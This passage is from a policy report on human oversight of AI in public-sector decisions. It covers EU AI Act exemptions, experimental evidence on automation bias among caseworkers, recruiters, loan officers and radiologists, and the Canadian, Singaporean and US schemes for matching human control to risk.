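| Recommends an outcome | High-risk | Same as for "strong" or "weak" | Same as for "strong" or "weak" |

In the EU, a tool loses the exemption once it starts to mark claims "strong" or "weak", just as it would if it marked them "refuse". The label is a value judgement, so the task is not procedural. Nor is the task preparatory, because the tool evaluates the individual claim. The tool also acts before the caseworker decides, so there is no finished human work for it to improve or compare. If it weighs the claimant's health, finances or reliability, it is probably profiling as well.

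The supplier could keep the exemption by replacing "weak" with "March payslip missing". The European Commission accepts a tool that spots incomplete forms so that staff can return them to the applicant. A missing payslip is a fact, and the claimant can send it. But if another program then closes the claim when no payslip arrives, the office has recreated part of MiDAS and must assess the two programs together. The filing and summarising functions would also lose their exemption under the rule on combined systems if the supplier sold all four functions as one product.

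The supplier could also have the tool run after caseworkers have decided and flag refusals that depart from earlier decisions in similar cases. That could qualify as detecting patterns, as long as the tool does not profile anyone and a person properly reviews each case it flags.

### When a summary leaves out evidence

Suppose a claimant's medical report runs to 40 pages. The tool's summary says that she can sit for most of the day but omits the statement on page 31 that her medication makes her fall asleep by noon. A caseworker who reads only the summary refuses the claim. Every sentence in the summary is true, and it contains no assessment of whether she qualifies.

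There is a good case for exempting such a tool. Every summary leaves something out, so if omissions ruled out the exemption, no summariser could qualify. The European Commission expressly exempts tools that summarise medical reports for benefit decisions, because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts neutral summaries of asylum interviews, as long as they don't add to what the applicant said, assess anyone's credibility or draw links to the law. A tired caseworker may miss the line on page 31 even without a summary, and a summary that cites its pages could make that line easier to find.

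The argument against an exemption is that choosing what to leave out means judging what matters. The European Commission does not exempt a tool that labels documents "less useful", and omitting a fact involves a similar judgement that nobody can see. The draft guidelines are not entirely consistent on this point. For courts, the Commission warns that a transcription tool may become high-risk if it also summarises or selects the key arguments.

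The condition that caseworkers must review the reports is also weaker than it looks. The provider claims the exemption before it knows how any office will use the tool, and offices buy summarisers largely to save reading time. The more time the tool saves, the less likely caseworkers are to be reading the reports.

Suppose specialists compare 500 summaries with the full reports and find that six omit a decisive fact, a rate of 1.2%. If each of the office's 10,000 monthly claims includes a report, about 120 summaries a month will omit a decisive fact. Caseworkers who read every report could catch all of these omissions. If they skip the report in one claim in five, about 24 decisions a month will rest on an incomplete summary, and claimants who lose as a result won't know the reason.

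Under Kupor's rule for AI that checks hiring files for errors before a job offer, officials must still make their own certification even if the AI gives no warning. Similarly, when a summary does not mention an impairment, caseworkers should not take that as evidence that the claimant has none.

On balance, the exemption seems right for a neutral summariser whose users really do read the reports. Where they decide from the summary alone, the office should treat the tool as consequential, whatever the provider has registered. The provider's finding could look like this:

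| Required content | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Summarises medical reports for caseworkers who decide benefit claims. Gives no score, recommendation or opinion on eligibility. |
| Listed use | Annex III, point 5(a): public authorities will use the summaries when they assess eligibility for essential benefits. |
| Condition and reasons | Preparatory task. The tool lists every document in the file and cites a page for each statement. The instructions require caseworkers to review the reports before deciding, and the software blocks a refusal until they have opened them. In a test of 500 summaries, specialists found six that omitted a decisive fact; the instructions disclose this. |
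| No profiling | The tool repeats what doctors wrote. It does not rate or predict the claimant's health, reliability or capacity for work. |

The finding should name the condition in words, because the draft guidelines sometimes cite the letter of one condition while describing another. It should also state the date, who approved it and the software version. An inspector can test nearly every statement in this example by repeating the trial or trying to refuse a claim without opening the report. A statement such as "A human reviews every summary" would give the inspector much less to test.

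The office should check the finding against its own records. The block on refusals proves only that a caseworker opened the report. If the log shows that caseworkers typically close a 40-page report after six seconds, the main reason for the exemption is false.

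## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A caseworker who reads every page of a medical report may still follow an AI tool when it is wrong. To find out whether reviewers improve decisions, researchers need cases with known answers. Ideally they compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, but many studies leave one of these out. That can mislead, because a caseworker may do much better with a good tool than without it but still make more mistakes than the tool would alone.

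### Benefits

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the hypothetical benefits office. In 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles were given 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the others also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, setting the chatbot's accuracy for each of these caseworkers between 53% and 100%.

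Caseworkers in the control group, who had no chatbot suggestions, answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with suggestions averaged 70%, and those with the best chatbots (at least 96% accurate) reached 76%. But the caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy, and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one.

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The share of correct answers to these questions was as follows:

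| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered correctly on their own. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four such questions. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did worse than if they had guessed.

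These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. The questions were deliberately difficult, and Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, though a real reviewer could. More than a third of participants failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

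A trial at Colorado's labour department produced more favourable results for human checking. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, had eight adjudicators draft follow-up questions for claimants and employers on past unemployment claims. In alternate weeks, they could use a language model that suggested topics and wrote a first draft. Senior staff then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

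Access to the model made no significant difference to the average quality of the adjudicators' drafts, and it saved only four seconds per draft, which could be chance. But the adjudicators did improve the model's drafts. They used them unchanged only 22% of the time, and the senior staff strongly preferred the edited drafts to the raw ones. The model helped two adjudicators whose unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', and who caught up when they had it.

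Eight adjudicators is a very small sample, and the department did not choose them at random. They worked without a backlog and knew that others would assess their drafts. The task may also explain the difference from the Los Angeles results. An experienced adjudicator can tell from the file whether a draft question fits the case, but someone who doesn't know a food stamp rule has no way to notice that a chatbot has got it wrong.

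### Hiring

In hiring, reviewers also have to notice a bias that they can't see in any single recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to read the CVs. They chose once without AI and three times with AI recommendations, some of which favoured one group.

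For well-paid jobs, participants without AI favoured white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Participants reproduced milder bias, at roughly the level the researchers had measured in real language models, almost exactly, and resisted a little only when the bias was extreme. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor.

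The participants came from an online panel, and most had little hiring experience. The experiment made the four qualified candidates about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without turning down a better candidate. It shows how easily a recommendation can sway a choice between similar candidates, which real recruiters often face. It is weaker evidence that recruiters would follow a tool that recommended an unqualified candidate. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

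Professionals did not do much better in an earlier experiment by the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided without AI advice, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

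The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed that AI's advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's. The fair AI reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, because participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country and could override the advice to choose them.

Money may explain part of this, because participants earned more if the people they chose performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance somewhat better in the data used to build it. In later interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. An employer that pays recruiters for speed or results should therefore not expect them to correct a biased tool just because they have been warned about it.

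### Lending

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from lending. Tian Lu ran a field experiment in which loan officers could override a highly accurate algorithm. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gains came from a few cases in which officers corrected specific errors. Frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Officers who could see which factors had driven each recommendation did not override much more often than the others, but they chose better cases, typically ones in which the reasons for the recommendation contradicted each other. As a result, the lender wrongly rejected fewer applicants without making significantly more bad loans.

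People also help when they have information that the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to record as numbers, such as an impression of how well someone runs a shop. They added less when their own interests differed from the lender's.

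Human review can help a lender identify credit risks but leave the borrower paying more. LendingClub, a US online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for verification by a person. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical credit profiles and finds that the verified ones paid higher interest rates. The increases also predicted later defaults better than the AI's prediction alone. The paper attributes this to better screening, although a higher rate can itself push someone into default.

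Reviewers may also prefer not to know about a tool's faults. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A lender that gives its staff full explanations and the right to override could therefore still discourage them from using either by tying their bonuses to repayment.

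### Medical advice from language models

Language models can now do better than doctors on some written diagnostic tests, but doctors do not automatically benefit from access to one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76% for their reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

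Someone had already examined the fictional patients and chosen which facts to write down, which is a large part of a doctor's work, so the result does not show that the physicians should have left the cases to the model. Later results also vary with how doctors use the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which physicians with GPT-4 improved modestly, and other work that suggests larger gains when doctors receive training or the model is part of a shared diagnostic process.

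Wrong advice misleads doctors too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians' diagnoses showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong. In a trial with real patients, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did little better than chance at telling from specialists' notes which consultations had involved a chatbot, so the specialists were evidently not copying its text on a large scale. This is more reassuring, but it does not show how they responded when the chatbot was wrong, because a doctor can adopt a mistaken diagnosis and write it up in their own words.

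### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the AI assessed each scan and sent it to one radiologist, or to two if the risk looked higher. It also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

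| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms. The trial's main measure, the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and they succeeded. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work, by 44% in the interim results, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer.

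The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports on 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 screened without it. At the published rates, that implies about 82 cancers diagnosed between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, so it must have found about 340 and 260 cancers, respectively. The AI group therefore had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, but a few might never have caused harm. Early detection is more likely to have helped, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

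The trial shows that this division of work does better than two unaided radiologists. It does not show how often radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, or how the AI would have done alone. The most useful feature for other fields may be that the AI decided how much attention each case got, while a trained person always looked at the original evidence. A benefits office gives up that direct review if it buys summaries so that caseworkers can skip the reports.

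### Earlier findings on radiologists, judges and human-AI teams

In an earlier laboratory study, radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when suggestions attributed to AI were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

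This is consistent with the Swedish result. After the first ten cases, this tool was wrong 30% of the time, so its users often saw suggestions that could mislead them. A very accurate tool may mislead users just as strongly each time it is wrong and still improve their overall results, because it is rarely wrong.

Judges have had risk scores for much longer than most officials have had AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a research review, finds that judges often override the scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when sentencing judges would depart from the score. Algorithmic advice has also had only a modest effect on people's predictions in laboratory studies. In one study, participants changed their predictions in just 7% of cases. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that a risk score made people's predictions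 more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone.

Later research found that a minority of judges did better than the algorithm. Information the algorithm lacked, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, helped to predict these judges' decisions but made predictions less accurate for the judges who did worse. The better judges seem to have used the extra information consistently, while the others overrode the algorithm more randomly. A court that looked only at its average override rate would miss this difference.

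*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, and there were gains in tasks where they created something, such as text. The combination tended to do better than both the person and the AI alone when the person was the stronger of the two, presumably because someone who knows more than the tool can tell when to trust it. The newer results from Los Angeles and Colorado fit this pattern well, but because the average covers such varied tasks, each specific task still needs its own test.

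### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias usually develops from sensible behaviour. A new caseworker checks every recommendation against the file and finds that nearly all are right. Checking takes effort and seldom changes anything, so the caseworker begins to check only what looks odd. When a wrong recommendation looks normal, the caseworker accepts it despite evidence against it in the file. Psychologists call this a commission error. In an omission error, the caseworker overlooks something because the tool didn't flag it, such as the drowsiness on page 31 that the summary left out.

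People also defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The paper adds that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This seems to conflict with Lu's experiment, where seeing the algorithm's reasons led to better overrides, probably because evaluators could compare the reasons with the case and notice contradictions. An explanation that a caseworker can't check against anything can only make the advice more persuasive.

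Anchoring affects reviewers who do think about the case. Suppose a caseworker would have put the chance that a claimant qualifies at 60%, but first sees the tool's estimate of 20%. The caseworker starts from 20%, finds reasons to raise it, and stops at 40% because that now seems reasonable. If approval requires a chance above 50%, the caseworker refuses a claim they would otherwise have approved, even though they disagreed with the tool's estimate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the risk score's influence on Green and Chen's volunteers to anchoring. Reading the file before seeing the estimate should therefore help, because the reviewer can then start from their own judgment.

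Selective acceptance is harder to detect because the reviewer appears to be exercising judgment. A loan officer who distrusts a group accepts the AI's refusals of its members without much thought, but looks for problems whenever the AI recommends approving one. Each override has a plausible reason, even though the overrides together reflect the officer's prejudice. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a design in which the AI passes its uncertain predictions to a human lender. If the lender's refusals correlate with race or sex, the groups refused more often can end up worse off than if the AI had decided alone. An organisation can detect selective acceptance only by comparing overrides for similar applicants from different groups.

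Reviewers often miss rare errors, even without prejudice. If 2% of the claims tool's approvals are wrong, a caseworker sees on average 49 correct ones for each mistake. In a 2005 experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*). A visual search is simpler than a benefit claim, but the result suggests that a reviewer who catches most errors in a test full of them will catch a smaller share in ordinary work.

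Frequent errors don't necessarily make people more alert. In Los Angeles, caseworkers did not become more sceptical of less accurate chatbots, though nobody told them which answers were wrong. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes a similar experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

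The last problem, loss of skill, takes months or years to appear. Caseworkers who rarely decide claims without AI get less practice, and newcomers may never learn to. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports early evidence from Poland. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those performed without AI a few months afterwards. The researchers did not assign the examinations at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a reviewer who passes a test when a tool is introduced may catch fewer errors a year later.

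### Green's critique and the replies to it

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, concludes from such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms as many policies assume they can. He argues that these policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. A government can justify adopting software that is too unreliable to decide alone by saying that it only advises officials. When the software goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who failed to notice.

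Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a secret commercial risk score at sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. The ruling relied on judges to give the score the right weight, without evidence that they could.

Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

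One argument for human review is that people contribute facts the tool lacks. The better judges and the loan officers with soft information did improve on the algorithm, and the Parliament Magazine article cites child welfare staff who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. This is a good argument where reviewers have other information, such as an interview with the claimant, but a poor one where they see only some of the data the tool used.

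A second reply is that a human reviewer can be held responsible for the decision. *Crediting Humans* (2025) lists assigning accountability and liability among the purposes of having a person in the process, alongside correcting the system. Unlike software, an official who signs a refusal can be questioned about it. But this accountability works against the official as much as for the claimant. If a caseworker has two minutes per file and no access to the tool's data, holding the caseworker responsible protects the managers who set up the process.

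Others value human decisions because they can adapt to different social settings and rest on reasoning that people can challenge, a view Wilson and colleagues attribute to the computer scientist Reuben Binns. This argument does not depend on whether reviewers are more accurate, so none of the experiments above refutes it. It supports giving claimants access to someone who will listen and can change the result, but an office can do that without having a caseworker approve all 10,000 claims. In Michigan, officials who merely followed the software's logic trees were of little help to claimants.

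The Parliament Magazine article accepts much of the evidence against human oversight but proposes that the EU require tests of how well oversight works. This is close to Green's remedy, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Green does not argue that computers should decide alone, and few defenders of human review would keep a reviewer who demonstrably changes nothing. Green adds that having a reviewer should not be treated as a safeguard until someone has tested what that reviewer does. The Swedish programme meets that standard because its researchers compared the whole arrangement with the old one on a very large scale. Outside review matters too, because an institution can ignore even good evidence, as in Robodebt, where officials kept using income averages after tribunals had rejected them.

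### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

As a tool becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overturn by mistake. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review increases the number of correct decisions only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*).

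In the benefits office, 300 of the 1,500 recommended refusals each month are wrong. If caseworkers correct half of these errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the correct refusals, they fix 150 decisions and get 60 wrong, a net gain of 90. If the provider then releases a model that gets only 30 of 1,500 refusals wrong, caseworkers with the same rates fix 15 and wrongly overturn about 74. The office then makes about 59 more mistakes a month than it would without their review.

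The office might still want the review, because caseworkers' corrections restore income to families entitled to it, while their new errors result in payments to people who are not. If the office considers a wrongful refusal at least five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the review does about as much good as harm, or more. The office should make that judgment openly. It could also try to lower *f*, for example by requiring caseworkers to cite a document whenever they overturn a refusal.

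Reviewers don't always follow a tool when it is right. Caseworkers in Los Angeles whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Telling staff to trust a tool more would also make them accept more of its errors, since they can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Claims that an AI is more accurate also need checking. The model that outscored physicians worked from carefully written cases, and a benefits tool may do well on past claims but fail when a form or an eligibility rule changes. High average accuracy can also hide a high error rate for a small group, such as people whose payslips are in another language. And if past decisions are used as the correct answers in the test, a tool that repeats old prejudices will look accurate.

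When a tool decides claims better than its reviewers do, people are most useful for what the tool can't do, such as phoning a claimant about a missing payslip, hearing an appeal, or noticing that several families have complained about the same mistake. Some reviewers also need to keep deciding claims without the tool's help, both to preserve their skill and because the office has no other way to find out whether the tool is still better than they are.

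## Matching the form of human control to the stakes

The benefits office can't give each of its 10,000 monthly claims an hour of an experienced caseworker's time. It has to choose which outputs a person sees, how much work that person does on each, and whether the check comes before or after the decision takes effect. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, notes that people can also exercise judgment earlier, while designing the system, but the office's tool is already in use.

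### Five forms of human control

Human involvement is greatest when a person decides with AI advice. A caseworker examines the whole claim and treats the output as one source among several. This takes almost as much work as deciding without AI, because the caseworker still reads the file and may have to phone the claimant. But the caseworker can catch errors that aren't visible in the output, such as a recommendation based on an incomplete set of payslips. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, calls this "human-in-the-loop" control and says the AI should supply enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights. The arrangement fails when caseworkers read the recommendation first and then look for reasons to agree with it, or when managers cut the time per file because they expected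 the tool to save time.

Having a person approve each output is cheaper. The tool prepares the decision, which takes effect only when a caseworker confirms it. At $30 a check, checking every claim costs the office $300,000 a month. A caseworker who compares the recommendation with the file can catch a misread payslip or a rule that doesn't apply to this claimant. Errors that don't show in the file usually get through, and so do many others once approving becomes a habit. The software can make this worse, for example if a caseworker can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree.

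The office can save more by having people review only selected cases, such as refusals, large payments and claims on which the tool reports low confidence. Reviewers then have more time for each file, but they can't catch errors in the cases they don't see, such as a small payment that the tool wrongly approves with high confidence. The office can find out what the selection rule misses by adding some random cases to the reviewers' queue.

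Staff can also let decisions take effect, audit a sample afterwards and halt the system if they find a serious fault. Sampling is good at finding errors that repeat. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of approvals at least once, staff need to check about 300 approvals at random, which costs $9,000 at $30 each. But finding the fault is not enough, as Robodebt showed. An audit does little for the person whose claim went wrong unless the office then traces everyone with the same error. It also fails if nobody has the authority to stop the system, or if the office has no other way to pay people while the system is off.

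Review on request involves humans the least, since a reviewer looks at a case only if the affected person asks. The office pays only for the reviews people request, and the claimant may supply facts that are not in the file. But many people never ask. In Michigan, only about 7% of the fraud cases in the agency's count ended in an appeal decision. People also need to know what to challenge. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), explains that someone refused a loan by an automated system may need to know what data it used, what period they covered and which risk factors it identified.

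An organisation can combine these forms and use different ones for different outputs of the same tool. Several governments have tried to specify which form a given use needs.

### Canada's score and its four levels

Canada's federal government bases the level of human involvement it requires on a points score. Before a department uses an automated system to make or support a decision about a client, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces this score. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that agencies including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the veterans' department have assessed systems this way. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the requirement applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by adding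 a human reviewer.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, sets out the current scoring rule:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score.
2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, meaning the measures it has taken to manage the risk, worth up to 77 points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
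4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

Two of the four levels require a person to make the decision. The requirements in this table follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). That document is a draft of the amendments the government made on 24 June 2025, so a department should take the binding wording from the directive itself.

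| Level | Score | Human involvement | Outside experts who review the system | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | System can decide alone; people take part in quality assurance and can override | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Same as Level I | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision after reviewing the output for accuracy and appropriateness | At least one | Head of the department |
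| IV: very high | 76–100% | Same as Level III | At least two | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set the same threshold. At the upper levels, it required human intervention at specific points in the process and a final decision by a human, but it did not specify what that person had to check. The draft improves on this by requiring a review of the output for accuracy.

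Suppose the hypothetical benefits office were a Canadian department and scored its claims tool honestly. The maximum for each area is the real one, but the tool's scores are assumptions:

| Risk area | Maximum | Claims tool | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 | Many claimants belong to disadvantaged groups; fraudsters may target the system |
| System | 17 | 8 | An outside company built the model |
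| Algorithm | 15 | 11 | The model is a trade secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | Only one type of decision, social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 33 | The task needs judgment, the tool handles every claim, and a wrongful refusal can do serious financial harm |
| Data | 55 | 30 | Personal information, free text and several data sources |
| Total | 169 | 97 | |

A score of 97 is 57% of the maximum, so the tool is at Level III and a caseworker must make every final decision. But if the office also earns 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to about 82, or 49%, and the tool drops to Level II, where it can refuse claims without a caseworker seeing them. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. The mitigation questions cover matters such as consultation, audit trails and privacy. These are worth having, but good answers don't reduce the harm to a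 family that loses its income by mistake.

The weights are also odd, because the questions about data are worth more points than those about impact. A system with the highest possible score for impact and none in the other areas would have 52 points, or 31%, which would put it at Level II. In practice, a system that dangerous would score points in other areas too, but a severe effect on people should require a minimum form of control whatever the total score.

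### Gaming a self-scored assessment

The team that wants to use a system usually answers the questions about it. For example, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an earlier version of the questionnaire, covers a machine-learning tool for employment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, the department may have to recalculate the benefit, which creates about 300,000 tasks a year. For old claims, the tool predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department closes the "no change" cases, and officers work on the others. Officers also check a random sample of the closed cases and recalculate any claim if the claimant asks.

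The tool scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high, and that the tool would have little or no effect on anyone's economic interests. It also reported that the tool was 90% accurate in identifying claims with no change, and that the worst case would be missing someone owed a higher benefit. If one in ten of the "no change" labels is wrong, every 10,000 closed cases include about 1,000 errors, some of them underpayments. The underpaid claimants have little reason to ask for a recalculation, because Level I required the department to publish a general explanation of the tool but not to notify claimants about it.

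The written reasons are the weakest part of the assessment. The department used the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, to explain why the effects on rights would be small, why there would be little effect on equality and dignity, and why the effects would be brief and reversible. The paragraph explains well why the department wanted the tool, but it does not address how the tool would affect claimants. Nothing in the document suggests bad faith, and Level I may be defensible, because officers can correct a payment later. But a team trying to game the assessment could have written much the same thing. Employment and Social Development Canada's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* lists the tool among those the department currently uses.

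Several features of the Canadian method reward optimistic answers. Under its instructions, a team that doesn't know an answer should select the option with the lowest score, so it can lower its total by not investigating. Many answers also depend on judgment. If the benefits office called a refusal "reversible" because claimants can appeal, and chose "moderate" where "high" was more accurate, it could easily lower the claims tool's score by 13 points, from 97 to 84. That would put the tool just inside Level II without any deduction for mitigation.

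One check is that departments publish their results, which is the only reason outsiders can see the repeated paragraph. Departments must also complete the assessment again before the system goes live and be ready to produce evidence for their answers. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* includes a question for expert reviewers about whether they found discrepancies that would indicate a different impact level. But Level I systems don't need an expert review, so a department that scores its system low enough avoids the person most likely to notice a discrepancy.

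The questions have improved. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments must now rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is the danger in the employment insurance tool. They must also describe how they rated the impact on rights. An organisation that uses its own scoring sheet could go further by having two teams score each system separately, one of which gains nothing if the system is approved. It should give any unknown answer the highest score until the answer is known.

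### Severity and probability in Singapore

Under Singapore's voluntary framework, organisations rate the severity and probability of harm as low or high instead of completing a long questionnaire. The two ratings place the organisation in one of four cells in a matrix, which it uses to choose among three forms of control. A person may have to act before any decision takes effect ("in the loop"), supervise and take over if something goes wrong ("over the loop"), or have no part in individual decisions ("out of the loop"). PDPC's *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020) gives map navigation as an example of supervision, because the driver can ignore the suggested route.

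The regulator gives the example of an online shop that recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer decides what to buy, so the shop can leave a person out of the loop no matter how likely a bad recommendation is.

Probability is harder to determine for the claims tool because it depends on what the errors are counted against. Wrongful refusals make up 3% of all claims, affect 3.5% of the people entitled to the benefit, and account for 20% of refusals. An office that wanted less human involvement could truthfully cite the first figure. It is more useful to place each kind of output in the matrix separately. Recommended refusals are quite often wrong, and the harm is severe when they are, so a person should be in the loop. Recommended approvals are wrong 2% of the time and do less harm, so supervision and sampling may be enough.

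Under the framework, organisations should also consider whether people can reverse the harm and whether human involvement is feasible. A person can't approve each order in high-speed financial trading, for example, but that doesn't make the harm any smaller. If review is impossible and the stakes are high, the organisation needs another way to limit what the system can do, or it shouldn't automate the task.

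Companies using this method have chosen different forms of control. Suade Labs, which sells software for analysing financial regulation, keeps a person in the loop because interpreting the results takes legal knowledge and a mistake could be expensive for its customers. Computer Weekly reports that DBS Bank chose human supervision for its anti-money-laundering model, so the model can make decisions about transactions on its own. Supervision would suit a model that dismisses unimportant alerts better than one that could freeze a customer's account.

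### The minimum practices in M-25-21

M-25-21, the US memorandum, has neither a score nor a matrix. Once a federal agency has classed a use as high-impact, the same minimum practices apply to all such uses. The Executive Office of the President requires agencies to:

- test the AI before deployment, under conditions that reflect its expected use;
- complete an impact assessment, which compares the AI with the existing process;
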